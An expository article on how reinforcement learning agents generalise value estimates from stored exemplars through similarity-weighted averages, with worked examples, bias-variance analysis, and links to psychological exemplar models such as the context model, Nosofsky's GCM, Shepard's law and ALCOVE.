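# Exemplar-based value generalisation in reinforcement learning: similarity-weighted averages, kernel methods and their biases

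## Values, and why a learner must generalise between states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error, and it has close ties to psychology and neuroscience. An agent (a program, a robot, or an animal whose behaviour a researcher wants to model) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many methods, the agent estimates the value of each situation, which is the reward it can expect from there onwards, and prefers actions that lead to high-value situations.

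Exemplar-based value generalisation is one way to estimate the value of a situation the agent has never met. The agent stores example situations, each with a number attached, and combines the numbers of those that resemble the new one, usually in a similarity-weighted average. This works when situations that look alike to the agent also have similar values, but otherwise gives misleading estimates. The reason to accept that risk depends on what a value is and how much experience it takes to learn one.

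### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history provides no further information about the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists poor state design among the things that can violate this assumption. An example would be a state that records where a cart is but not how fast it is moving.

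A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a grid called "cliffworld" as an example throughout. The agent starts in the lower left corner, and the goal is nine columns to the right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, walking off a cliff gives −100, and either event ends the episode. Any other step gives −1. If an agent is three steps from the goal and goes straight there, its rewards are −1, −1 and 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is −1 − 0.9 + 40.5 = 38.6.

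Jensen gives three readings of the discount factor $\gamma$. The agent may care more about rewards that come soon. Or the task may have a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending or changing at each step, so that later rewards are weighted by the chance that the agent is still there to collect them. Or $\gamma$ may only be a way to make learning less noisy. This last reading fits best with the practice of evaluating trained agents without discounting.

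The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent with action values can pick the best action by comparing them, whereas an agent with only state values must also know where each action leads. Action values also distinguish between actions whose outcomes a state value combines into one number. For example, in a cell at the edge of the cliff, one action may lead towards the goal while another gives a reward of −100.

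A state's value depends on the agent's policy. When Jensen computed the state values of cliffworld for an agent that moves at random, cells near the cliff had low values even when they were close to the goal, because the agent often falls off. Under the best policy, all the cells had high values. So whether two neighbouring states have similar values can depend on how the agent behaves, and may change as it learns.

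The values of different states constrain one another. The value of a state equals the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value of the state it expects to land in. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In the three-step example, the last state before the goal has value 50. The state before it has value −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, and the state before that has value −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6, the same number as before.

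Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, prove that with finitely many states and $\gamma$ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. Putting two different guesses at all the values through the right-hand side and subtracting the results cancels the rewards. This leaves, at each state, $\gamma$ times a probability-weighted average of the old differences. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so after each pass the largest gap between the guesses is at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two guesses that start up to 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one pass and at most about 1.2 apart after twenty. Repeated passes therefore bring any starting guess ever closer to the true values.

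### Learning values from experience

Those passes require the transition probabilities, which an agent seldom has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the three classical methods. Dynamic programming applies the Bellman equation directly and needs the model. Monte Carlo learning needs no model. The agent waits until the episode ends, then averages the complete returns that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning also works from raw experience, but the agent updates after every step, using its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards it hasn't yet seen. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the usual name for this, bootstrapping, which means updating one value estimate with the help of another.

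The quantity that drives the update is the TD error, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent currently estimates $V(s)$ at 20, receives a reward of −1, and moves to a state whose value it estimates at 30. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is −1 + 27 = 26 and the TD error is 6. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 20 to 20.6. But if the true value of the next state is 40, the target should have been 35. The update correctly raised the estimate, but it used a target that was 9 too low.

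Q-learning, the best-known algorithm for action values, has the same form. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Models of Representation Learning* (Jones and Cañas, 2010) gives its error as $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, which uses the value of the best action in the next state as that state's value.

Because of bootstrapping, the first time an agent in cliffworld reaches the goal, the reward of 50 affects only the value of the state just before the goal. On the next direct run, it also affects the value of the state one step further back, and so on. Jensen shows the TD error moving backwards along the path in this way as training goes on.

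### Why one entry per state fails

The simplest way to store values is a table with a separate entry for every state, or for every pair of state and action. Q-learning with a table converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The first condition is impractical when there are many states.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Jones and Cañas tested learners on a grid task with three to eight dimensions and seven levels on each, so the number of states ranged from 343 to 7⁸ = 5,764,801. With eight dimensions, the agent can move in either direction along each one, which gives 16 actions per state and more than 92 million action values to learn. Their learning curves cover 3,000 steps, enough to visit at most about one in 1,900 of those states, and the agent needs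 to visit each state many times. They left tabular Q-learning off the plot because it did so badly.

Even the smallest version of the task was too big for a tabular learner to cover in 300 steps. With 343 states and six actions, the table has 2,058 entries, and the learner has updated at most 300 of them by then. The values that Jones and Cañas show at that point vary irregularly from one state to the next, because the agent had too little experience of most states to estimate their values reliably.

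Yet the task is simple. The goal states form a layer through the middle of the space. Reaching any of them gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives a reward of −1. The optimal action values depend only on a state's position along the one dimension that crosses the layer, so seven sets of action values, one for each position, could replace the table's 5.8 million. A table can't exploit this because it updates each entry only from visits to that entry's own state.

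Continuous variables make the problem worse because no state ever recurs exactly. A robot arm that measures a joint angle to many decimal places will not produce the same reading twice, so a table would gain a new entry at each step and never reuse an old one. An engineer can divide each variable into bins, but an arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and ten bins for each give 10¹² cells. Coarser bins reduce this number, but the table then treats all the states in a bin as one state, which is itself a crude way of generalising. Belomestny and colleagues accordingly reserve exact tables for finite problems of moderate size and call function approximation essential beyond that.

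### Two ways to generalise

Generalising here means using experience of other states to help estimate the value of one state. There are two broad ways to do this.

One way to generalise is to fit a parametric function. The designer picks a formula with a fixed number of adjustable weights, and each experience changes the weights and can then be discarded. (Some systems keep old experience for a while and train on it again, but they don't need it to estimate a state's value.) The formula may be a neural network with millions of weights or as simple as $\hat V = w_0 + w_1 d$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. All states share the weights, so an update at one state also changes the estimates at others. With the TD error of 6 and learning rate of 0.1 from above, the standard update at distance 2 adds 0.6 to $w_0$ and 1.2 to $w_1$. The estimate at distance 2 rises by 3, and the estimate at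 distance 5 rises by 6.6, even though the experience didn't come from there. This is efficient if values really do lie on a straight line, but otherwise correcting one estimate can make another worse.

The agent can instead store exemplars, which are states it has visited, each with a number for its value. It estimates the value of a new state only when needed, by comparing that state with the exemplars. A similarity function determines how much each exemplar counts, and if similarity falls off quickly with distance, a new exemplar immediately changes nearby estimates and barely affects distant ones. The designer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the values form a line or a curve. However, memory use grows with experience, and each query requires a search through the exemplars. Storage is still small compared with a table, since eight coordinates for each of 3,000 visited states come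 to 24,000 numbers.

Storing exemplars takes little memory, but three thousand of them are sparse in a space of 5.8 million states, so the similarity function has to be broad enough to include exemplars some way from the current state. Similarity can also be based on something other than distance on a grid. Foster and Jones (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention*, start from research on analogy, where two situations are alike if they share a structure. Whatever the measure, the designer or the learning algorithm has to set its range.

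### Bias and variance

Statisticians judge an estimate by two kinds of error, bias and variance. Suppose the agent gathered its experience afresh many times and formed a new estimate each time. The bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The expected squared error against the true value is the square of the bias plus the variance. Measuring the error against a single noisy return adds the variance of that return, which no estimate can remove. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call this added term the Bayes error.

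Suppose that states lie in a row with true values 10, 11, 12, 13 and so on, and that the agent has seen one return from each. The returns are independent and correct on average, and each has a variance of 16. The agent estimates the value of the first state, which is 10, by averaging the returns of the first $n$ states with equal weight.

| States averaged | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
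|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.8 | 17.8 |

Averaging over four states cuts the error by more than half, even though three of the four have a different true value from the state being estimated. Averaging over nine gives a larger error than using the single return. Averaging reduces variance whatever the true values are, because independent errors partly cancel. The bias comes from differences between the states' true values. Had all nine states been worth 10, averaging over them would have left no bias and an error of 1.8. The estimate for a state in the middle of the row would also be unbiased, since its lower and higher neighbours balance out. Wider generalisation can therefore raise bias but doesn't have to. The systematic error it brings when the true values differ is called smoothing bias.

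More data changes the best width. With a hundred returns from each state, every variance in the table shrinks by a factor of 100 and the biases stay the same. Using the first state alone then gives an error of 0.16, compared with 2.29 for averaging over all four. An agent that never narrows its similarity function keeps the bias however long it learns.

Bootstrapping involves a similar trade-off between noise and bias. A complete return is correct on average, but it includes the noise from every step until the end of the episode. A TD target is usually less noisy because it uses only one step of real experience, but it inherits any error in the next state's estimated value.

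Jones and Cañas argue that generalising reduces variance but increases bias, and that a learner can avoid this dilemma by generalising selectively. Their grid task shows why selection matters. Besides the tabular learner, they ran one with a fixed similarity function that fell off equally fast along every dimension, at a rate chosen to suit this learner best in three dimensions. After 300 steps, its action values were more accurate than the tabular learner's. But they still varied among states at the same level of the relevant dimension, where the learner should have averaged more, and were too similar across states at different levels, where it should have averaged less.

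## How a similarity-weighted average estimates and learns values

Foster and Jones build their 2017 model around a pool of exemplars. The number stored with an exemplar $E$ is its exemplar value, $v(E)$. To estimate the value of a state $S$, the agent computes the similarity between $S$ and every exemplar, divides each similarity by the total, and uses the results as weights:

$$a(E) = \frac{\text{sim}(S,E)}{\sum_{E'} \text{sim}(S,E')}, \qquad \tilde V(S) = \sum_E v(E)\,a(E)$$

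The quantity $a(E)$ is the exemplar's activation, which is its weight in the estimate. The activations add up to one, so the estimate is a weighted average of the exemplar values. The full model also multiplies each similarity by a learned attention weight for that exemplar. These attention weights all start at 1, and they cancel out as long as they are equal.

### A worked estimate

Suppose states are points on a line and similarity is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between two points. The agent has three exemplars, at 0, 1 and 3, and needs to estimate the value of state 1.5.

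| Exemplar at | Exemplar value | Distance from 1.5 | Similarity | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.212 |

The estimate is 0.212 × 2 + 0.576 × 4 + 0.212 × 10 = 4.85. The exemplar at 1 gets more than half of the weight because it is closest. The exemplars at 0 and 3 store different values, 2 and 10, but get equal weights because they are equally far away and the weights depend only on distance.

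The estimate depends strongly on how sharply similarity falls off with distance. In Foster and Jones's model, a parameter $\theta$ sets how specific generalisation is, and the counterpart here is to define similarity as $e^{-\theta d}$. With $\theta = 3$, the nearest exemplar gets 91% of the weight and the estimate is 4.18. With $\theta = 0$, all three exemplars are weighted equally and the estimate is their plain average, 5.33.

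The formula also has a justification in statistics. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, show that the weighted average is the best constant to fit to the data around the query, if errors at similar points matter more. To see this, choose the number $c$ that minimises

$$\sum_E \text{sim}(S,E)\,\big(c - v(E)\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $\sum_E \text{sim}(S,E)\,(c - v(E)) = 0$, and solving for $c$ gives the similarity-weighted average. This average is also the height at which a horizontal bar comes to rest if each data point pulls on it through a vertical spring whose stiffness is the point's similarity to the query. In the example, springs of stiffness 0.22, 0.61 and 0.22 pull towards heights of 2, 4 and 10, and the bar comes to rest at 4.85.

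This makes 4.85 the best summary of the exemplar values under those weights, but it may still be a poor estimate of the true value at 1.5. If the true value is 4.5, weighting by similarity reduces the error from 0.83, for the plain average, to 0.35. If the true value is 5.5, weighting increases the error from 0.17 to 0.65.

*Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating state values in reinforcement learning for language models, proves that similarity weighting does not increase the absolute bias if it shifts the estimate from the plain average towards the true value and not too far past it. The shift depends on the covariance between the weights and the values, meaning how far the more similar states tend to have higher or lower values than the rest. A temperature parameter in the similarity function can limit the size of the shift, but the proof assumes that the shift is in the right direction.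 Whether it is depends on the task. The most similar states must have the values closest to the true one, or at least values that err in a direction that offsets the plain average's error.

### Learning from the TD error

In Foster and Jones's model, the agent estimates the value of each possible next state and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\tilde V(S)/\tau}$. The parameter $\tau$ controls how often the agent picks states with lower estimates. For example, if it can move to state 1 or state 1.5, with estimated values of 4.05 and 4.85, it chooses state 1.5 about 69% of the time when $\tau = 1$.

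Once the agent has moved and chosen its next state too, it can compute a TD error. The model follows a rule called SARSA, in which the target uses the estimate for the state that the agent actually chose. (Q-learning would use the best available one.) The TD error $\delta$, multiplied by the learning rate $\alpha$ and the exemplar's activation, gives the change in each exemplar value. Foster and Jones (2013), in *Analogical Reinforcement Learning*, use the same rule in an earlier version of the model without attention weights:

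$$\Delta v(E) = \alpha\,\delta\,a(E)$$

The update is gradient descent on the squared error, with the target held fixed. If $v(E)$ goes up by one, the estimate goes up by $a(E)$, so the values of the exemplars with the most influence on the estimate change the most.

Suppose the agent at 1.5 receives a reward of 1.5 and estimates the next state's value as 5, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, and the TD error is 1.15. With a learning rate of 0.5, the exemplar at 1 gains 0.5 × 1.15 × 0.576 = 0.33, and the other two gain 0.12 each. The exemplar values are now 2.12, 4.33 and 10.12.

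The update raised the stored value of the exemplar at 3 even though it was already above the target of 6. The rule corrects the combined estimate, which was too low, by moving the values of all contributing exemplars in the same direction.

With these new values the estimate at 1.5 is 5.09. A table with the same learning rate would have moved its entry halfway to the target, to 5.42. The average moves less because each activation enters the calculation twice, first when the agent divides the correction among the exemplars, and again when it combines them into a new estimate. The change in the estimate is therefore

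$$\Delta \tilde V(S) = \alpha\,\delta \sum_E a(E)^2$$

In the example, the squared activations sum to 0.42, so the estimate moves by 0.42 × 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.24. If $n$ exemplars have equal activations, the sum is $1/n$, and learning slows in proportion. With a fixed target and a learning rate of 0.5, a table needs four visits to remove 90% of an error at one state, the three exemplars above need ten, and a hundred exemplars with equal activations would need about 460.

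Foster and Jones named slow learning as a limitation of their 2013 model and attributed it to gradient descent with many weights. A designer can offset this slowness by dividing each step by the sum of squared activations, but this makes every update more sensitive to noise in the target.

The sum of squared activations also determines how much averaging reduces noise. If the exemplar values are independent noisy returns, each with variance 16 as in the earlier table, their weighted average has a variance of 16 times this sum, or 6.7 in this example. When the weight is spread over many exemplars, both noise and each new error therefore have less effect on the estimate.

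An update also changes the estimates at states the agent did not visit. In the example, the estimate at state 3 rises by 0.15, from 8.98 to 9.12. The estimate at state 1 rises by 0.26, slightly more than at 1.5, the state the agent visited, because the exemplar at 1 received the largest correction and state 1 depends on that exemplar even more than 1.5 does. The change at state 1 helps only if the estimates for states 1 and 1.5 tend to be wrong in the same direction.

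### Where the exemplars come from

In Foster and Jones's 2013 model, the agent starts with an empty pool of exemplars. On each trial it adds the state it moves to with a probability inversely proportional to the number of exemplars it already has, so the pool grows with the square root of the number of trials. If the probability is exactly one divided by the size of the pool, an agent with 100 exemplars takes about 100 more trials on average to add the next one. It will have about 141 exemplars after 10,000 trials and about 1,414 after a million. Foster and Jones's only stated reason for this rule is that it seems to perform well.

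The rule also gives early experience a large share of the pool. The first 100 exemplars come from roughly the first 5,000 trials, and the next 100 from the following 15,000. New errors keep changing the exemplars' values but not their positions. If a better policy takes the agent into a part of the state space it rarely reached at first, the agent has few exemplars there and must rely on more distant ones.

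When the estimate is an average, the starting value of a new exemplar matters. Suppose the agent adds an exemplar at 1.5 to the original three. If its value starts at 0, the estimate at 1.5 immediately drops from 4.85 to 2.49, because the new exemplar is the most similar one and so has the largest weight. The 2017 model of Foster and Jones also creates schemas, which are abstract patterns that two situations share, and adds them to the pool as exemplars. It sets the value of a new schema to the current estimate for the state that gave rise to it.

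The same policy gives the new exemplar at 1.5 the value 4.85. This leaves the estimate there unchanged, because adding a value equal to an average does not change the average. But the estimate at state 3 falls from 8.98 to 8.32, because there is now one more exemplar nearby with a value below 10. Storing a state can therefore change the agent's estimates for other states, even when the agent has received no new reward.

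A larger pool also makes each estimate slower to compute. Foster and Jones suggest a two-stage search for cases where measuring similarity takes a lot of computation, such as when the agent has to match up the relations between parts of two situations. The agent would first use a quick comparison of simple features to select a fixed number of candidates, then do the slower comparison only for those. Any exemplar that the quick comparison misses has no effect on the estimate, so a good similarity function does not help if the first stage discards the exemplars it would have weighted heavily.

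### Averages and sums

The learner that Jones and Cañas tested on the grid task instead multiplies each exemplar's number by its similarity and adds up the results, without dividing by the total similarity. For the three exemplars above, this unnormalised sum is 0.223 × 2 + 0.607 × 4 + 0.223 × 10 = 5.10. It is close to the average of 4.85 only because the similarities happen to add up to 1.05, which is close to 1.

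If the agent stores a second copy of each exemplar, the sum doubles to 10.21 and the average is still 4.85. The sum therefore depends on how many exemplars the agent has stored near a state as well as on their values. Uneven copying also affects the average. With two copies of the exemplar at 3 and one of each of the others, the sum is 7.33 and the average is 5.75. Atkeson and colleagues describe weighting as equivalent to replicating the relevant data. Conversely, storing a second copy of an exemplar has the same effect as doubling its similarity. The 2017 model does not allow duplicates, but many slightly different exemplars from one region can still outweigh a few from another.

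Widening the similarity function changes the sum much more than the average. When $\theta$ falls from 3 to 0, the average rises from 4.18 to 5.33, while the sum rises from 1.03 to 16. This may explain a finding by Jones and Cañas, whose learner adjusts its similarity function as it learns. They report that in tasks with continuous predictions, this adjustment worked well only when they normalised the function.

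Their normalisation fixes the total similarity over the whole space at one, regardless of where the agent has exemplars. On a line, the area under $e^{-d}$ is 2, so each similarity is halved and the sum in the example becomes 2.55. With an exemplar at every whole number, the halved similarities measured from any whole number would add up to 1.08, so the weighted sum of values would be close to an average. When exemplars are sparse, the missing ones have the same effect as exemplars with a value of zero.

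Unlike a sum, an average always lies between the lowest and highest exemplar values, because the activations are nonnegative and add up to one. If every $v(E)$ is between 2 and 10, then $\sum_E v(E)\,a(E)$ is at most $10 \sum_E a(E) = 10$ and, by the same argument, at least 2. The doubled sum of 10.21 is higher than any stored value.

This property prevents wild estimates, but it also prevents correct ones outside the range. If true values keep rising to the right of state 3, the average can't rise with them. With the similarity function used here, its estimate is 8.98 at states 3, 10 and 100, because moving further right shrinks all three similarities by the same factor, which cancels out in the division. The sum instead falls towards zero and is 0.01 at state 10.

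Zero isn't generally a better guess than 8.98, and it could be far too optimistic where every move has a negative reward. But the average doesn't show that state 100 is far from anything the agent has seen. The total similarity does, but the agent loses that information when it divides by the total. An agent that needs to know how well its experience supports an estimate can keep the total and check it separately.

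### What the stored number stands for

An exemplar value can be an observed return, which the agent records once and leaves as it is. Gershman and Daw (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals*, propose that people and animals may estimate values in this way, from memories of single episodes weighted by their similarity to the present situation. Written as an average over remembered episodes $m$, with starting states $s_m$ and returns $G_m$, the episodic estimate is

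$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\sum_m \text{sim}(s,s_m)\,G_m}{\sum_m \text{sim}(s,s_m)}$$

A single episode is enough to change this estimate, with no learning rate or repeated correction. The range property here means that the agent never predicts a return higher than the highest it remembers or lower than the lowest.

An agent can also store a transition, consisting of a state, the reward that followed, and the next state, and compute a TD target from it when needed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a stored transition with a reward of 1.5 contributes 6 when the agent estimates the next state's value at 5. If that estimate later rises to 7, the transition contributes 7.8 without the agent having to revisit the state, whereas a stored return would not have changed.

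In Foster and Jones's models, by contrast, the number is a coefficient that the agent learns from TD errors. Jones and Cañas call the corresponding numbers in their learner "pre-generalization action values", because the agent must combine them to get its actual estimates. Their update is also simpler than the one above. It changes only the number for the current state and action, by the learning rate times the TD error, and this change affects the estimates for other states through the similarity function.

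A learned coefficient need not equal the value of its state. In the original example, the exemplar at 3 stores 10, but the estimate at state 3 is 8.98 because the exemplars at 0 and 1 receive 16% of the weight there. If the 10 were an observed return, this gap could be useful, since a single return is noisy and the neighbouring exemplars may correct it. If the 10 is a learned coefficient, the agent can close the gap by adjusting the coefficients.

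Suppose that the true values at 0, 1 and 3 are 2, 4 and 10, and that the agent visits the three states repeatedly, with these values as targets. Its exemplar values will approach 0.72, 4.23 and 11.24, the only ones for which the averages at the three states equal 2, 4 and 10. Two of the exemplar values lie outside the range of the true values because they have to offset the influence of neighbouring exemplars. The range property still holds, but it limits the estimates to the range of the exemplar values, which can be wider than the range of the targets the agent has met.

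The coefficients also depend on one another. If the agent deletes the exemplar at 1 after this training, the estimate at state 3 rises from 10 to 10.74, higher than any target in its experience. If the exemplars had held observed returns of 2, 4 and 10, the same deletion would have raised the estimate from 8.98 to 9.62, which is within the range of the returns. Foster and Jones's 2017 model deletes an exemplar when its attention weight falls below zero.

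When the agent has more exemplars than states it has learned about, the learned exemplar values also depend on their starting values. If the agent only ever visits state 1.5, with a fixed target of 6, exemplar values that start at 2, 4 and 10 end up at 2.58, 5.57 and 10.58. If all three start at 0, they end up at 3.02, 8.20 and 3.02. Both sets fit the agent's experience equally well, giving an estimate of 6 at state 1.5, but at state 3 the first gives 9.67 and the second 3.61.

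## Exemplar models of category learning and human choice

Jones and Cañas took the idea of exemplars from research on how people categorise things. A leading view in the 1970s was that people who meet many members of a category form an impression of its average member, or prototype, and judge new items by their distance from it. People classify a prototype they have never seen about as quickly and accurately as the items they trained on, which seemed to support this view strongly. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that stored examples are enough to explain this finding. A prototype resembles many members of its own category and few members of any other, so a person who only compares it with remembered examples will also classify it well.

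### The context model

In Medin and Schaffer's context model, the probability that a person puts item $x$ in category A is the total similarity of $x$ to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to all stored exemplars:

$$P(A|x) = \frac{\sum_{E \in A} \text{sim}(x,E)}{\sum_{E} \text{sim}(x,E)}$$

This is the similarity-weighted average from the previous section, with a value of 1 for members of A and 0 for all other exemplars.

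The model calculates the similarity of two items by multiplying one number for each dimension. The number is 1 if the items match on that dimension and between 0 and 1 if they differ. In Medin and Schaffer's example, items have four dimensions (colour, form, size and position), each coded as 1 or 0. Suppose every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, and a person who has learned six items now sees the item 0101.

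| Exemplar | Category | Mismatches with 0101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0001 | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0000 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0011 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.09 |

The similarities to A add up to 0.417 out of a total of 0.687, so the exemplar model predicts that the person will choose A 61% of the time. Most of the similarity to A comes from the single exemplar 0001. A prototype model predicts 50% if all dimensions count equally, because the new item matches each of the prototypes, 1111 and 0000, on two dimensions.

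The models also make different predictions for the training items. Items 1111 and 0000 both match their own prototype perfectly, so a prototype model with equal weights predicts that they are equally easy. The context model predicts 88% correct for 1111 and 78% for 0000, because the closest neighbour of 0000 is 0001, which belongs to the other category. Medin and Schaffer tested such contrasts in four experiments with geometric forms and drawn faces, and the context model consistently fitted better.

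Close exemplars have so much influence because mismatches combine by multiplication. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, one exemplar with a single mismatch and another with three contribute 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327, while two exemplars that each have two mismatches contribute 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. This helps a learner that stores values if the closest exemplar's value is representative. If that value came from one lucky episode, the more distant exemplars can do little to correct it.

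### Attention-weighted distance

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to dimensions that vary continuously. His generalized context model keeps the choice rule and computes similarity from a weighted distance:

$$d(x,E) = \Big[\sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i - E_i|^r\Big]^{1/r}, \qquad \text{sim}(x,E) = e^{-c\,d(x,E)}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ stretches or shrinks dimension $i$, and $c$ sets how fast similarity falls off overall. With $r = 1$, the distance is the sum of the differences along each dimension, which suits dimensions that people can easily attend to separately. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the context model's multiplication rule is a special case. A factor of 0.3 for each mismatch corresponds to $c\,\alpha_i = 1.2$. With $r = 2$, the distance is the straight-line distance.

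Attention to the dimension that separates two categories makes the model more accurate. For example, four items lie at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in category A and the two on the right in category B. With $c = 1$ and both attention weights at 1, the model classifies each corner correctly 73% of the time. Moving all the attention to the horizontal dimension, so that the weights are 2 and 0, raises accuracy to 88%, because the two members of each category now count as identical and the categories are further apart.

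A model with adjustable similarity can fit a lot of data, so independent evidence about similarity is valuable. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky had people learn a separate response for each of 16 items and counted how often they confused one with another. He used multidimensional scaling to work out each item's position in a psychological space from these errors. From the same positions, he could accurately predict how people performed in four categorisation tasks, provided that the attention weights could differ between tasks. One fixed similarity function therefore wasn't enough, even for the same people and items, because which items should count as similar depended on what the person had to predict.

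### Why similarity might fall off exponentially

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard published an argument that supports the exponential in Nosofsky's formula. Shepard and Kannappan restate it in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal finds that a plant is good to eat. Other plants of the same kind are also good to eat, and they occupy some region of the animal's psychological space. The animal knows that this "consequential region" includes the plant it has eaten, but not how large the region is or where it ends. The problem is to work out how confident the animal should be that a plant at distance $d$ from the first is also good to eat.

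In one dimension the region is an interval. If its length is $s$ and the first plant could be anywhere inside it, the chance that it also covers the second plant is $1 - d/s$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $s$. An animal that knew the length would therefore generalise along a straight line down to zero. Since it doesn't, it has to average over possible lengths. Long intervals are more likely to have included the first plant at all, so a length with prior probability $p(s)$ counts in proportion to $s\,p(s)$:

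$$g(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty (1 - d/s)\,s\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds} = \frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}$$

If the animal knows only the average length, $1/\mu$, the maximum-entropy prior is $p(s) = \mu e^{-\mu s}$. The top integral is then $e^{-\mu d}/\mu$ and the bottom integral is $1/\mu$, so $g(d) = e^{-\mu d}$. Other reasonable priors give nearly exponential curves.

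The pattern holds quite widely. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports it with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States about three sets of natural images. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same pattern in bees that had learned a rewarded location, for both distance from a landmark and direction to it.

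The law can justify less in a value learner. Shepard assumes that evolution has shaped psychological space so that natural kinds are not, on average, stretched in any direction. This assumption is what makes closeness in that space informative about consequences, and a robot's raw sensor readings have no such history. *Commentary on: Shepard 2001, and Tenenbaum & Griffiths, 2001* objects that psychologists have tested the law mainly with confusions between items, whereas generalising means deciding whether two items share a consequence. People can easily tell a lemon from a lime and still expect both to be sour. Likewise, an agent may distinguish two states perfectly and still have good reason to give them the same value.

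Even when closeness is informative, how steeply similarity should fall off with distance depends on the task. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) analyses a learner that must both identify individual items and generalise between them. With unlimited precision, a steep fall-off is best for both. When the learner can compute similarity only to limited precision, a gentler fall-off helps generalisation but makes individual items much harder to identify.

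### ALCOVE: learning the weights from error

The context model has nothing to say about how learning proceeds from trial to trial. John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a neural network model from the early 1990s, fills this gap. As Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes it, the network has one unit for every training exemplar, and a stimulus activates each unit according to Nosofsky's similarity function. Each exemplar $j$ has an association weight $w_{kj}$ to every category $k$. The output for a category is an unnormalised sum, and the probability of choosing it grows exponentially with that output:

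$$o_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\text{sim}(x,E_j), \qquad P(k) \propto e^{\phi\,o_k}$$

After each response the learner hears the right answer. The error $\delta_k$ is the target for category $k$ minus the output, and ALCOVE changes both sets of weights by gradient descent on the squared error. With $r = 1$, and with $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_\alpha$ as learning rates, the rules are

$$\Delta w_{kj} = \lambda_w\,\delta_k\,\text{sim}(x,E_j), \qquad \Delta \alpha_i = -\lambda_\alpha\,c \sum_k \delta_k \sum_j w_{kj}\,\text{sim}(x,E_j)\,|x_i - E_{ji}|$$

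Foster and Jones use the first rule for exemplar values, except that they divide the similarities by their total. The second rule lowers attention to a dimension if exemplars that differ along it moved the output in the right direction, and raises attention if they moved the output in the wrong direction.

Suppose the four-corners example has a single output, with a target of 1 for the left side and −1 for the right, and the association weights have reached 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. For the bottom-left item the output is 0.43, so the error is 0.57. Because the exemplars on the right lower the output, the horizontal attention weight rises from 1 to 1.14 with $\lambda_\alpha = 1$. The top-left exemplar raises the output, and the vertical weight falls to 0.93. The model must learn some associations before it can learn which dimensions matter, since neither attention weight would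 change if all the association weights were still zero.

Kruschke uses this delay to explain a pattern in learning rules with exceptions. In a simulation, most items followed a simple rule along one dimension, but two exceptions near the boundary appeared four times as often as the other items. ALCOVE learned the exceptions first. Later, when attention had moved away from the irrelevant dimension, it became more accurate on the rule-following items than on the exceptions. Kruschke first presented this result without human data.

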